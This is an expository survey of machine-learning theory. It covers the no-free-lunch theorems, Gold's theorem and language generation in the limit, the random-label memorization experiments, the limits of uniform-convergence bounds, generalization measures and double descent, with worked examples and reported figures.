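Capacity bounds and hardness theorems must cover data that nobody has described mathematically. The theory of initial weights can mostly avoid this problem because its randomness comes from the weights, which engineers draw from a distribution they chose. An average-case assumption that would be doubtful for photographs is therefore true of an untrained network.

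The predicted quantities are also easy to check because, as Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network. Such checks matter because some of the theory's other assumptions are false. To calculate how gradients travel, Schoenholz and colleagues assumed that the backward pass uses a fresh set of random weights, although it uses the same weights as the forward pass. They measured gradients in 240-layer networks and found the calculation accurate except close to the boundary, where the limited width of real layers matters. The spin-glass theory of local minima also relied on false independence assumptions, but it had no comparable check on the quantities it described.

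The predictions were also modest, because they concerned only whether a network could start to learn. A gradient that shrinks a trillionfold will prevent that on almost any task. The trained network's accuracy depended on the data, which the theory barely covered.

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 post by a sceptic, credits this line of work with predictions confirmed in practice. It also says that maximal update parametrization, a rule for carrying hyperparameters over from small networks to large ones, came out of this work.

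## No-free-lunch theorems and Gold's theorem on language learning

In the 1990s, theorists proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that if every conceivable problem is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other, or better than guessing. The theorems average over the problems a learner might have to solve, which nobody draws at random, whereas the theory of initial weights averages over random numbers that engineers do draw.

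### Three inputs and two labels

Suppose there are only three possible inputs, A, B and C, each labelled yes or no, which allows eight functions. A learner sees that A and B are both yes and has to predict C. Two functions fit what it has seen, and they give C opposite labels. A rule that continues the pattern and predicts yes is right for one of them, and so is a rule that predicts no. The same is true for the other three ways of labelling A and B, so every rule is right about C for exactly four of the eight functions.

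Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general version. The theorem covers only errors on inputs outside the training set, since a learner could get the others right by memorizing them. If all target functions are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error, which is one half for yes-or-no labels. The result also applies to methods for choosing between algorithms, such as cross-validation, which trains several candidates on part of the data and picks the one with the lowest error on the rest. Under the same assumption, cross-validation does no better on average than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the highest error.

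Prediction rules have the same distribution of mistakes across all possible histories, as well as the same average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of someone guessing on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings went. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

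Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for search, where an algorithm looks for the lowest value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one point after another. They assumed finitely many points and values, and counted only evaluations at new points. If all functions are equally likely, the value at a new point is equally likely to be any possible value, whatever the algorithm has found so far. The choice of the next point therefore makes no difference, and an algorithm that always moves uphill finds low values as quickly, on average, as one that moves downhill.

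### The worst-case version

Many courses teach a different theorem, from a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. *No Free Lunch*, a lecture slide deck from NTUA, gives it for yes-or-no labels. If the number of training examples is less than half the number of possible inputs, then for any learning algorithm there is a source of data that some function labels perfectly, but on which the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of a test error of 1/8 or more.

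The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs, of which the algorithm sees at most m. Averaged over all labelings, it is wrong on half of the inputs it hasn't seen, so its average error is at least 1/4. There must then be some labeling on which its average error is at least 1/4. Because error can't exceed 1, the error on that labeling must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2025) published a computer-checked proof of the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

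By Wolpert's theorem, all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all problems. The textbook theorem establishes only that each algorithm fails on some problem where another succeeds, so one algorithm could still beat another on nearly every problem. The problem on which an algorithm fails can differ from one algorithm to the next, and it may never come up in practice.

The textbook theorem also needs a source that spreads its examples over more inputs than the training set can cover. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the original theorem does not apply if the source is known to concentrate on few inputs. The number of examples sufficient for learning then depends on how concentrated the source is and can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs.

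### A separate method for every problem

Many people concluded that no general-purpose learner could do well across fields, so each problem needed its own method. Wolpert and Macready encouraged this conclusion by warning that good results on a few sample problems are a poor guide to other problems. They also wrote that a problem's structure helps only if it is known and reflected in the choice of algorithm.

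The inference became a standard part of teaching. Levine's 2016 course notes, *Learning Theory*, use the theorem to explain why students have to learn so many algorithms instead of just the best one. He advises only that they try several methods and use whatever is known about the problem, and he adds that neural networks succeed partly because people can easily adapt them. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) still uses the theorem as the starting point for its argument that large general models won't replace specialized ones.

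In practice, however, machine learning has moved toward more general methods. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe how methods hand-designed for each task gave way to a few kinds of neural network, and then increasingly to the transformer alone. Transformers now handle text, images, speech and tables, and AlphaFold 2 uses their central operation, attention, to predict protein structures. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), researchers can often apply the architecture to a new kind of data with little trouble.

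The strong form of the forecast was therefore wrong. Some tailoring remains, since engineers still decide how to cut an image or a recording into pieces, and AlphaFold contains much protein-specific design. Most fields also train their own weights. But the no-free-lunch theorems are about learning methods, and largely the same method has worked in all these fields. *The Illusion of Replacement* also makes a more careful argument from other theorems, which show that some kinds of structure impose computation or data requirements that a larger model of the same type can't avoid unless the architecture, the representation or the data supplies the structure.

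### An average over noise

The forecast failed because real problems don't resemble a uniform sample of functions. With 1,000 possible inputs, a yes-or-no function is a list of 1,000 bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the list. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ programs of at most 900 bits, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions. So at most one function in 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, can be described by a program at least 10 percent shorter than the full list. Almost all the others are indistinguishable from a series of coin tosses, so knowing some of their values doesn't help predict the rest.

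Goldblum and colleagues illustrate how strange the uniform assumption is with a sequence of a million 1s. Under that assumption, the next item is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. They also prove that if labels are uniformly random, with high probability no classifier much smaller than the dataset can do appreciably better than guessing, even on its training examples.

To show that real data differ from uniformly random data, they compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with an ordinary compression program. The chance that uniformly random data of the same original size would compress so well is below 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. Shuffling the reviews' contents before compression more than doubled the compressed size, so most of the saving came from the order of the text. Trained networks could also compress the labels of image collections and of many tables.

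Compressible data only help if the learner favours the right kind of simplicity, which Goldblum and colleagues tested in several ways. In one test, they turned rows of tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel per column. Small convolutional networks designed for photographs learned to classify these images well, even though neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other. A bound based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of this performance. In another test, GPT-3 assigned exponentially higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to those with longer ones.

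GPT-3's preference for simple sequences is unsurprising, because it was trained on a great deal of human text. Untrained networks are a better test of a built-in bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated binary sequences of length 100 and measured their complexity. The average was 98.36 for uniformly random sequences, 98.00 for an untrained GPT-2 and 46.34 for the largest trained GPT-2. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between the random sequences and the untrained network's is certainly real, but it is very small, and nearly all of the preference came from training.

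Goldblum and colleagues also questioned the belief that small datasets need small models. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, scored 93.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 69.8 percent on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. A larger vision transformer scored 72.0 and 81.1 percent on the same datasets. A weighted combination of the two models, with a penalty for relying on the larger one, scored 93.9 and 81.1 percent. But on CIFAR-100, the combination scored 72.0 percent, three points below GoogLeNet alone. They describe several of their experiments as proofs of concept and acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically what real-world datasets are like.

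### What Wolpert and the critics make of the theorems

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems were ever meant to recommend a uniform distribution. He regards the uniform average as a tool, and considers another formula more fundamental. If P(f) is the probability that the world presents problem f, an algorithm's expected performance is

the sum over all f of P(f) × (the algorithm's performance on f)

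An algorithm does well if it is good at the problems that are likely to come up. In the example with three inputs, suppose "all yes" and "all no" each have probability 0.4 and the other six functions split the remaining 0.2 equally. After two yeses, predicting a third yes is right 92 percent of the time.

Wolpert argues that anyone who assumes a non-uniform world must still defend a particular kind of distribution, because the algorithms come out equal again when averaged over all possible distributions P(f). Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average has the same problem as the first, since Wolpert gives no good reason to weight all distributions equally. They put the burden of proof on whoever assumes uniformity, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept only the weaker conclusion that no rule based on data alone succeeds in every situation where some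 other rule does.

They also argue that many standard methods are not rules of that kind, because they take both data and a model, which is a class of functions that the user thinks contains a good one. Given enough data for the size of the class, the function with the fewest training errors provably performs close to the best in the class, while the one with the most errors performs close to the worst. Cross-validation has the same advantage over anti-cross-validation among the candidates the user supplies.

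This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, since the guarantee holds for any source of data. Wolpert answers that the guarantee fixes the target and averages over training sets, whereas a user has one training set and doesn't know the target. The guarantee also counts inputs the learner has already seen. But in a uniformly random world, a small class of functions would hardly ever fit the data. The chance that any of 1,000 functions fits 50 random labels perfectly is about one in a trillion. Someone who finds such a fit has strong evidence against the uniform assumption, unless they were already certain of it.

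Justifying a learning method relative to a model leaves open why the model is any good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this is a particular problem for deep learning, where it is hard to separate the method from the model.

Goldblum and colleagues go further, arguing that the theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models. Wolpert had already responded to a similar argument, that a learner can escape the theorems by preferring short programs. He said that this simply assumes a particular P(f). He is right about the logic, and Goldblum and colleagues also accept that learners need a bias. But the theorems don't determine how many fields one bias can work in, which is an empirical question.

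Wolpert and Macready's advice that structure must be known in advance has held up less well. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proves that for some problems, such as those where the output depends on only a few directions in the input, a network trained by noisy gradient descent can discover the structure from the data.

The theorems have since entered the debate about general AI. In December 2025 LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS", arguing that human intelligence is itself specialized. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, though he accepted that any finite system must specialize somewhat (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper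 that LeCun co-wrote, uses the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AI that require true generality. The argument works against a system meant to be best at every conceivable problem, but not against one that is good at everything people do.

### Gold's theorem and innate grammar

An older impossibility theorem played a similar part in a debate about how children learn language. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out a language from examples of its sentences. He treated a language as a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, and an adversary presents strings from one of them in any order, as long as every string in that language eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many guesses, it names the right candidate and keeps naming it from then on, even if it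 can't tell that it has found the right one.

*Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts Gold's proof that this is impossible even for some simple families of languages, such as the languages that machines with a fixed, finite memory can recognize. An example with integers in place of sentences shows why. Let L₀ contain 0, 1, 2 and so on. L₁ also contains −1, L₂ also contains −1 and −2, and so on, while L∞ contains every integer.

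The adversary presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names L₀, then presents −1 and continues upwards until the learner names L₁, then presents −2, and so on. If the learner never names the next language, it has failed on that language. If it names them all, every integer eventually appears, so the sequence is a complete presentation of L∞, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

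Learning is difficult here because examples from a language never contradict a guess that includes the whole language and more. If the adversary also had to present labelled strings from outside the language, the learner could always guess the first candidate on its list that agreed with everything so far. This would work because every wrong candidate before the right one would eventually be ruled out.

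Children hear mostly correct sentences, and parents rarely correct their children's grammar systematically. From the 1970s, some linguists and psychologists combined these observations with Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with knowledge that rules out most conceivable grammars. (Noam Chomsky's case for innate grammar was older and didn't depend on the theorem.) Gold had been more cautious, suggesting that the possible human languages might be a restricted class, that children might receive negative evidence in some unrecognized form, or that the order of sentences might help them.

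Gold's theorem doesn't show that any restriction must be specific to language. It also assumes that an adversary chooses the examples, which poorly describes how parents talk to children. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner can identify certain probabilistic grammars from positive examples if the sentences are drawn at random with the grammar's own probabilities. The absence of a sentence is then evidence too. If half the numbers drawn from L∞ were negative, twenty draws in a row would include no negative number only about once in a million times.

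Language models later learned to write grammatical text from examples, with no grammar built in and hardly any sentences labelled as wrong. This refutes the forecast that a general-purpose learner could not acquire grammar in this way. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody has shown that a model identifies English in Gold's sense, and training text doesn't come from an adversary. Children may still need a stronger bias than a transformer has, since GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), thousands of times more than a child hears.

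### Generating a language without identifying it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's adversary but changed the goal. Their learner has to produce new strings instead of naming the language, and from some point on, all of those strings must belong to the language. They proved that this is possible for every list of candidates, even an infinite one, provided each language is infinite. For the sets of whole numbers, the learner can simply answer with a positive number higher than any it has seen, since that number belongs to every candidate.

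The general method has to avoid guessing a language that is too large. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a generator that uses the first candidate to fit the examples can get stuck on a language that contains the true one plus other strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead looks for critical languages. A candidate is critical if it contains every example so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. After n examples, the algorithm takes the last critical language among the first n candidates and outputs a new string from it.

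This works because examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that lacks part of the true language. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the true language, so the true language becomes critical. Any critical language further down the list is then a subset of the true language, so its strings are safe to output. The algorithm never determines which candidate is the true one.

The result removes Gold's theorem as an objection in principle to learning to write from text alone. But language models were already doing this when the result appeared, and it doesn't explain how they do it. Transformers don't search lists of languages, and for an infinite list the result sets no general limit on how many examples the learner needs. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan gave another algorithm for finite lists, which succeeds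 after a number of distinct examples that depends only on the list.

The generator's output also has limited variety. In the example with whole numbers, it never produces a negative number, even if the target is L∞. *On the Limits of Language Generation* treats this as a conflict between avoiding hallucination (invalid output) and avoiding mode collapse (output that misses much of the language). It proves that a large class of generators cannot avoid both for most collections of languages, much as identification is impossible for most collections. Negative examples remove this obstacle too.

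In 2025, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* extended the comparison to programs that check a model's output. A detector trained only on correct statements faces the same impossibility as Gold's learner, but one that also receives labelled false statements can succeed for every countable collection. These results assume Gold's adversary, so they predict the behaviour of real detectors no more reliably than Gold's theorem predicted grammar learning.

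Later work studies how efficient a generator can be. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) considers generators with limited memory. In another 2026 paper, Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju give an algorithm whose speed is almost impossible to improve for one language on the list without needing more examples for another.

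## The random-label experiments and the failure of uniform convergence, 2016 to 2020

If labels are random, no learner can do better than guessing on new examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on random labels to find out whether the networks could memorize them. The networks memorized the labels, which ruled out several standard explanations of why large networks generalize.

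### Training on random labels

Most of the experiments used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Two of the four networks were small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet, and the other two were fully connected, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Zhang and colleagues trained each network on the true labels, then again after replacing every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes. They left the step size and other hyperparameters unchanged. All four networks fitted the true labels perfectly.

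| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception's generalization gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, between 1.5 and 3.5 according to a 2026 forum post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*.

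The networks could also fit the training set when the experimenters scrambled each image's pixels differently or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. Inception began to fit these images sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. When only some labels were random, the network still fitted the whole training set, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of random labels without retuning.

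Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d inputs each. The n hidden units share the same d input weights, chosen so that each example has a different weighted sum. Each unit has its own threshold and output weight, which account for the other 2n. The thresholds are spaced so that each example, in order of its sum, activates one more unit than the last.

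The output weights can then be found one at a time. Suppose three examples have sums s of 1, 2 and 3, the units compute max(0, s), max(0, s − 1) and max(0, s − 2), and the outputs should be 1, 0 and 1. The first example activates only the first unit, so that unit's output weight must be 1. The first unit then contributes 2 on the second example, so the second weight must be −2. On the third example the first two units contribute a total of −1, and a third weight of 2 brings the output to 1. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images in these experiments, the formula gives 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest of the four networks had.

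### Explanations that the experiment rules out

A bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples has the same value for true and random labels. If the bound holds for every source of data, that value must be at least 90 points, because the gap is that large with random labels. The bound therefore can't explain why the gap with true labels is only 14 points.

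This argument applies to the VC dimension and to two other standard measures. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best-fitting function in a class matches random labels. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring it directly, and the result is near the maximum of 1. Uniform stability is a limit on how much replacing one training example can change the trained network's loss. It depends only on the training method, so it is the same for true and random labels.

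The random-label experiment rules out one defence of the classical theory, that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can represent. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error and test error would have to stay close even on random labels. Test error on those labels is 90 percent, so training error would also have to be high, but it was almost zero.

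Another possible reply is that regularization keeps large networks from overfitting. Regularization includes weight decay (penalizing large weights), dropout, and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Removing weight decay and random cropping reduced Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent. On ImageNet, removing all regularization reduced accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 percent, a large drop, but still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. With data augmentation as the only regularizer, accuracy was 72.95 percent.

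Regularization also did little to prevent memorization. With both dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 percent of random labels. On CIFAR-10, the one exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization helps but is probably not the fundamental reason that networks generalize.

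### Bounds that depend on the trained weights

The argument about random labels doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the weights training finds, since these may differ between true and random labels. Peter Bartlett's 1998 bound depends on the weights in this way, but it doesn't cover ReLU networks. In 2014 Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro had argued from experiments that something other than a network's size must limit its capacity, and many theorists began looking for a suitable measure of the weights.

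*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) used the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch its input. In a ReLU network, the product of these norms limits how much a small change in the input can change the output. The paper combined this product with the margin, here the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.

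Margins alone are meaningless in such a network, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing a single answer. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound has to divide the margins by the norms to be valid. If there are n training examples and no input is longer than B, the 2017 theorem has roughly this form, with high probability and for every γ above zero:

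test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + about BR/(γ√n)

R is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, multiplied by a factor that measures how far the matrices are from fixed reference matrices. The number of weights appears only inside logarithms.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after normalization the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Normalized margins could therefore distinguish true labels from random ones, which the VC dimension cannot do. By the same measure, MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, on which this network had a high test error, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues used the measure to compare tasks rather than to give numerical guarantees, and left open why gradient descent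 should find large normalized margins.

Zhang and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt that small norms explain good generalization. They fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, choosing the solution with the smallest norm. Preprocessing the images with a standard wavelet filter lowered the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 percent but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

### Guarantees that get worse with more data

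Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether the new bounds improve as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST digits, stopping each run when 99 percent of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur's group grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, over the whole range, the test error becomes about 11 times smaller and the bounds about 43 times larger.

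The bounds have √n in the denominator, but the product of the spectral norms in the numerator grew in proportion to n, so the bounds grew as data were added. The old VC bounds are vacuous for such networks too, but they fall with more data.

These networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. The result therefore depends on the training settings, though the problem did not show up in test error. In a blog post for Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, they repeated the test on artificial data and replaced the fixed margin γ with the median training margin. Using the median lets half the training examples count as errors and makes the last term of the bound as small as it can reasonably be, but the term still mostly grew.

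### A proof that uniform convergence can fail

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some cases no uniform convergence bound can work, whatever norm it uses. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than the number of training examples, n. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the squared length of each example's noise is about 32.

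The weights start at zero, and a single training step adds y times the input for every training example. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of all the training noise, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is right when its output has the same sign as y, so y times the output should be positive. If D is 10,000 times n, the results are as follows:

- On a new example, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4. The noise is unrelated to the training noise and typically contributes about 0.3 in either direction, so the answer is almost always right.
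- On a training example, the example's own noise is part of the weights and contributes about 32 more. The total is about 36.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every example of a training set S produces a dataset S′ that the classifier gets entirely wrong, although its error on new data is almost zero. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is as likely to occur as S.

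A uniform convergence bound must hold for every classifier in the class, on all datasets except an unlucky fraction δ. If δ is at most a quarter, the unlucky datasets and their reversals together have a probability of at most one half, so the bound must hold on both some well-behaved training set S and its reversal S′. The classifier trained on S has a test error near zero and an error of 100 percent on S′, so the bound has to allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points between the two. The proof still works even if the class contains only classifiers that this training method actually produces, all of them with tiny test error.

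Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then built S′ by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label, and the network got every point of S′ wrong. The boundary it had learned ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around each training point. This part of the argument relies on an experiment because nobody could calculate the trained weights exactly. They conjectured that ordinary deep networks also learn boundaries that are simple overall but intricate near the training data.

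The proof covers two-sided bounds, which limit how far test error can be above or below training error. In the example, the error on S′ is higher than the test error, so the large gap is in the harmless direction. The proof would not apply to a bound that limited only how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no purely one-sided technique, and they showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually present as one-sided, also give nearly vacuous guarantees here. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay. They also don't rule out bounds based on weaker forms of stability that take the data into account.

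### Ranking thousands of networks

A bound with a useless numerical value might still predict which of two networks will generalize better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. The main analysis, on CIFAR-10, used all 2,187 combinations of seven hyperparameters with three values each. They trained the networks to about the same training loss so that the loss itself would not reveal which ones generalized better.

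They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation with the generalization gap. The correlation is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, −1 if it reverses every pair, and about 0 if its ordering is no better than chance.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 |
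| Number of weights | −0.175 |
| VC dimension (upper bound) | −0.251 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 |

Sharpness is high if a small change to the weights, in the worst direction, raises the training error to 10 percent. The path norm is based on the squared products of the weights along every path through the network. The best sharpness measure ordered about 74 percent of pairs correctly. The spectral bound, similar to the one from 2017, ordered about 77 percent of them incorrectly. Depth caused much of this failure, because deeper networks had smaller gaps in this study but much larger products of norms. Dropout also tends to reduce the gap, but it was associated with larger norms.

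These overall scores can make a measure look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that captured only depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362, almost as much as the path norm. They therefore also averaged correlations over groups of networks that differed in a single hyperparameter. On this stricter score, the depth-only measure would get 0.11, while sharpness got 0.516 and the path norm 0.311. The spectral bound's score was still negative, at −0.434.

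Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory should be judged by its worst failure rather than its average performance, because a theory that predicts well on average can still be completely wrong about some kind of change. They made 1.6 million ranking comparisons with 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, changing one setting at a time. For every measure, there was at least one change whose effect it predicted in the wrong direction with every random seed.

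That standard is severe because one bad case among many is enough to fail a measure. Some measures did well on most changes, and most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. But many failed in most cases when depth changed, and a few norm-based bounds again grew with the training set. The effect of width was hard to judge because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between different widths showed a change in the gap larger than the noise.

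### The dispute over what was refuted

*The paper that killed deep learning theory* says that the random-label experiments arguably ended the classical programme of explaining deep networks with generalization bounds. Its author remembers "cautious optimism" in early 2016 that somebody would soon find the sense in which trained networks are simple. The author also calls the claim a bit of an exaggeration and wants more theoretical research, though of a different kind. One commenter objected that bounds like the VC dimension are only one part of theory, and that newer approaches, such as the study of very wide networks, offer their own explanations of generalization.

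Sterkenburg and colleagues deny that the experiments contradict the classical theory. Limited capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every source of data, but a network can succeed on a particular source without it. In their view, these networks don't meet the theory's conditions, so the theory can't explain why the networks succeed. Zhang and colleagues had similarly described the problem as a difficulty in explaining generalization.

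Many specialists had never treated the bounds as numerical forecasts. Dziugaite and colleagues write that no expert would be surprised to find a published bound vacuous. They give the usual defence, that bounds reveal which factors matter or inspire new algorithms. This defence is reasonable, but bounds that reveal which factors matter should also predict whether changing a factor improves or worsens generalization, and the spectral bounds often got the effects of depth and of more data backwards.

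Some people still read capacity theory as a forecast. One forum post argues that if the VC bounds were tight, a network with even 100,000 weights should be useless on new data. This treats a worst-case result as a prediction about ordinary data.

The optimists of 2016 expected theorists to understand large networks soon, but this had not happened by 2020, two decades after the deadline in Jackel's bet with Vapnik.

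## Double descent and the defence of classical theory, 1989 to 2026

In the textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, with the best size at the bottom. The networks in the random-label experiments were far larger than this supposed best size and still did well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the U is only the first part of a longer curve, which they called double descent. Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training set perfectly. Beyond the threshold it falls again, often to below the bottom of the U.

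Their cleanest test used a network with one layer of fixed, random hidden weights, so training adjusted only the N output weights. They fitted it to 10,000 MNIST digits by least squares. When many settings of the output weights fitted perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm solution. With N near 10,000, the classifier was useless on new digits. With N much larger, it did better than the best network with N below 10,000.

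Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for random forests and for small networks with all their weights trained. With 4,000 images of digits in ten classes, the trained networks reached the threshold at about 40,000 weights, which is the number of examples times the number of classes. That rule doesn't hold in general. Zhang's group had already fitted 95 percent of random labels on ImageNet with a network of about 24 million weights, when the rule would require about a billion.

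### Larger networks, longer training and more data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same curve in modern networks. They trained residual networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 after mislabelling up to 20 percent of the training images. With no wrong labels, test error levelled off around the threshold. As the share of wrong labels grew, the plateau became a peak and moved towards larger networks. On CIFAR-100, and for transformers trained to translate, a peak appeared even with no wrong labels added. Some transformers did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000, because the extra data moved the threshold closer to their size.

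Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the number of parameters with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It depends on the labels and the length of training. The VC dimension depends on neither, so it can't account for a peak in test error that moves when the labels change. Longer training also raises effective complexity, which suggests that a single long run could show double descent. In large networks trained on noisy labels, test error did fall, rise and fall again during training.

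Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, repeated this test on three fully connected networks, with 30 percent of the labels wrong. In the largest network, test loss rose between about 100 and 7,000 passes through the data and then began to fall. The two smaller networks fitted the wrong labels equally well but had no second descent, so fitting the noise isn't enough to cause one.

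The general hypothesis is hard to refute. It predicts that extra complexity helps when a model's effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may help or hurt in between. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rule for how wide that middle range is.

In practice the peak often does not appear. In most of the experiments in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), test error fell without a peak as networks grew, and double descent appeared when the experimenters added label noise. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size, and that suitable regularization removes it.

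### Why least squares has a peak

A small example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but noise has changed the answer in the only training example to 1. A model with one feature multiplies that feature by a weight. If the feature is 0.1 in the training example, the weight must be 10 to fit the noisy answer, and the model then outputs 10 on a new example with a feature of 1.

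With 100 features, each 1 or −1, many settings of the weights fit the training example. In the smallest, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, with the same sign as its feature in that example, so each feature contributes 0.01 and the contributions add up to 1. On a new example with random signs, the contributions largely cancel, and the typical error is only 0.1.

A model with as many parameters as examples usually has exactly one perfect fit, however extreme its weights. With fewer parameters, it can't fit all the noise. With more, the learner can choose a mild solution from among many. For n examples and p independent Gaussian features of variance 1, noise of variance 1 adds p/(n − p − 1) to the average squared test error when p is below n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. For 100 examples, the results are as follows:

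| Parameters | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
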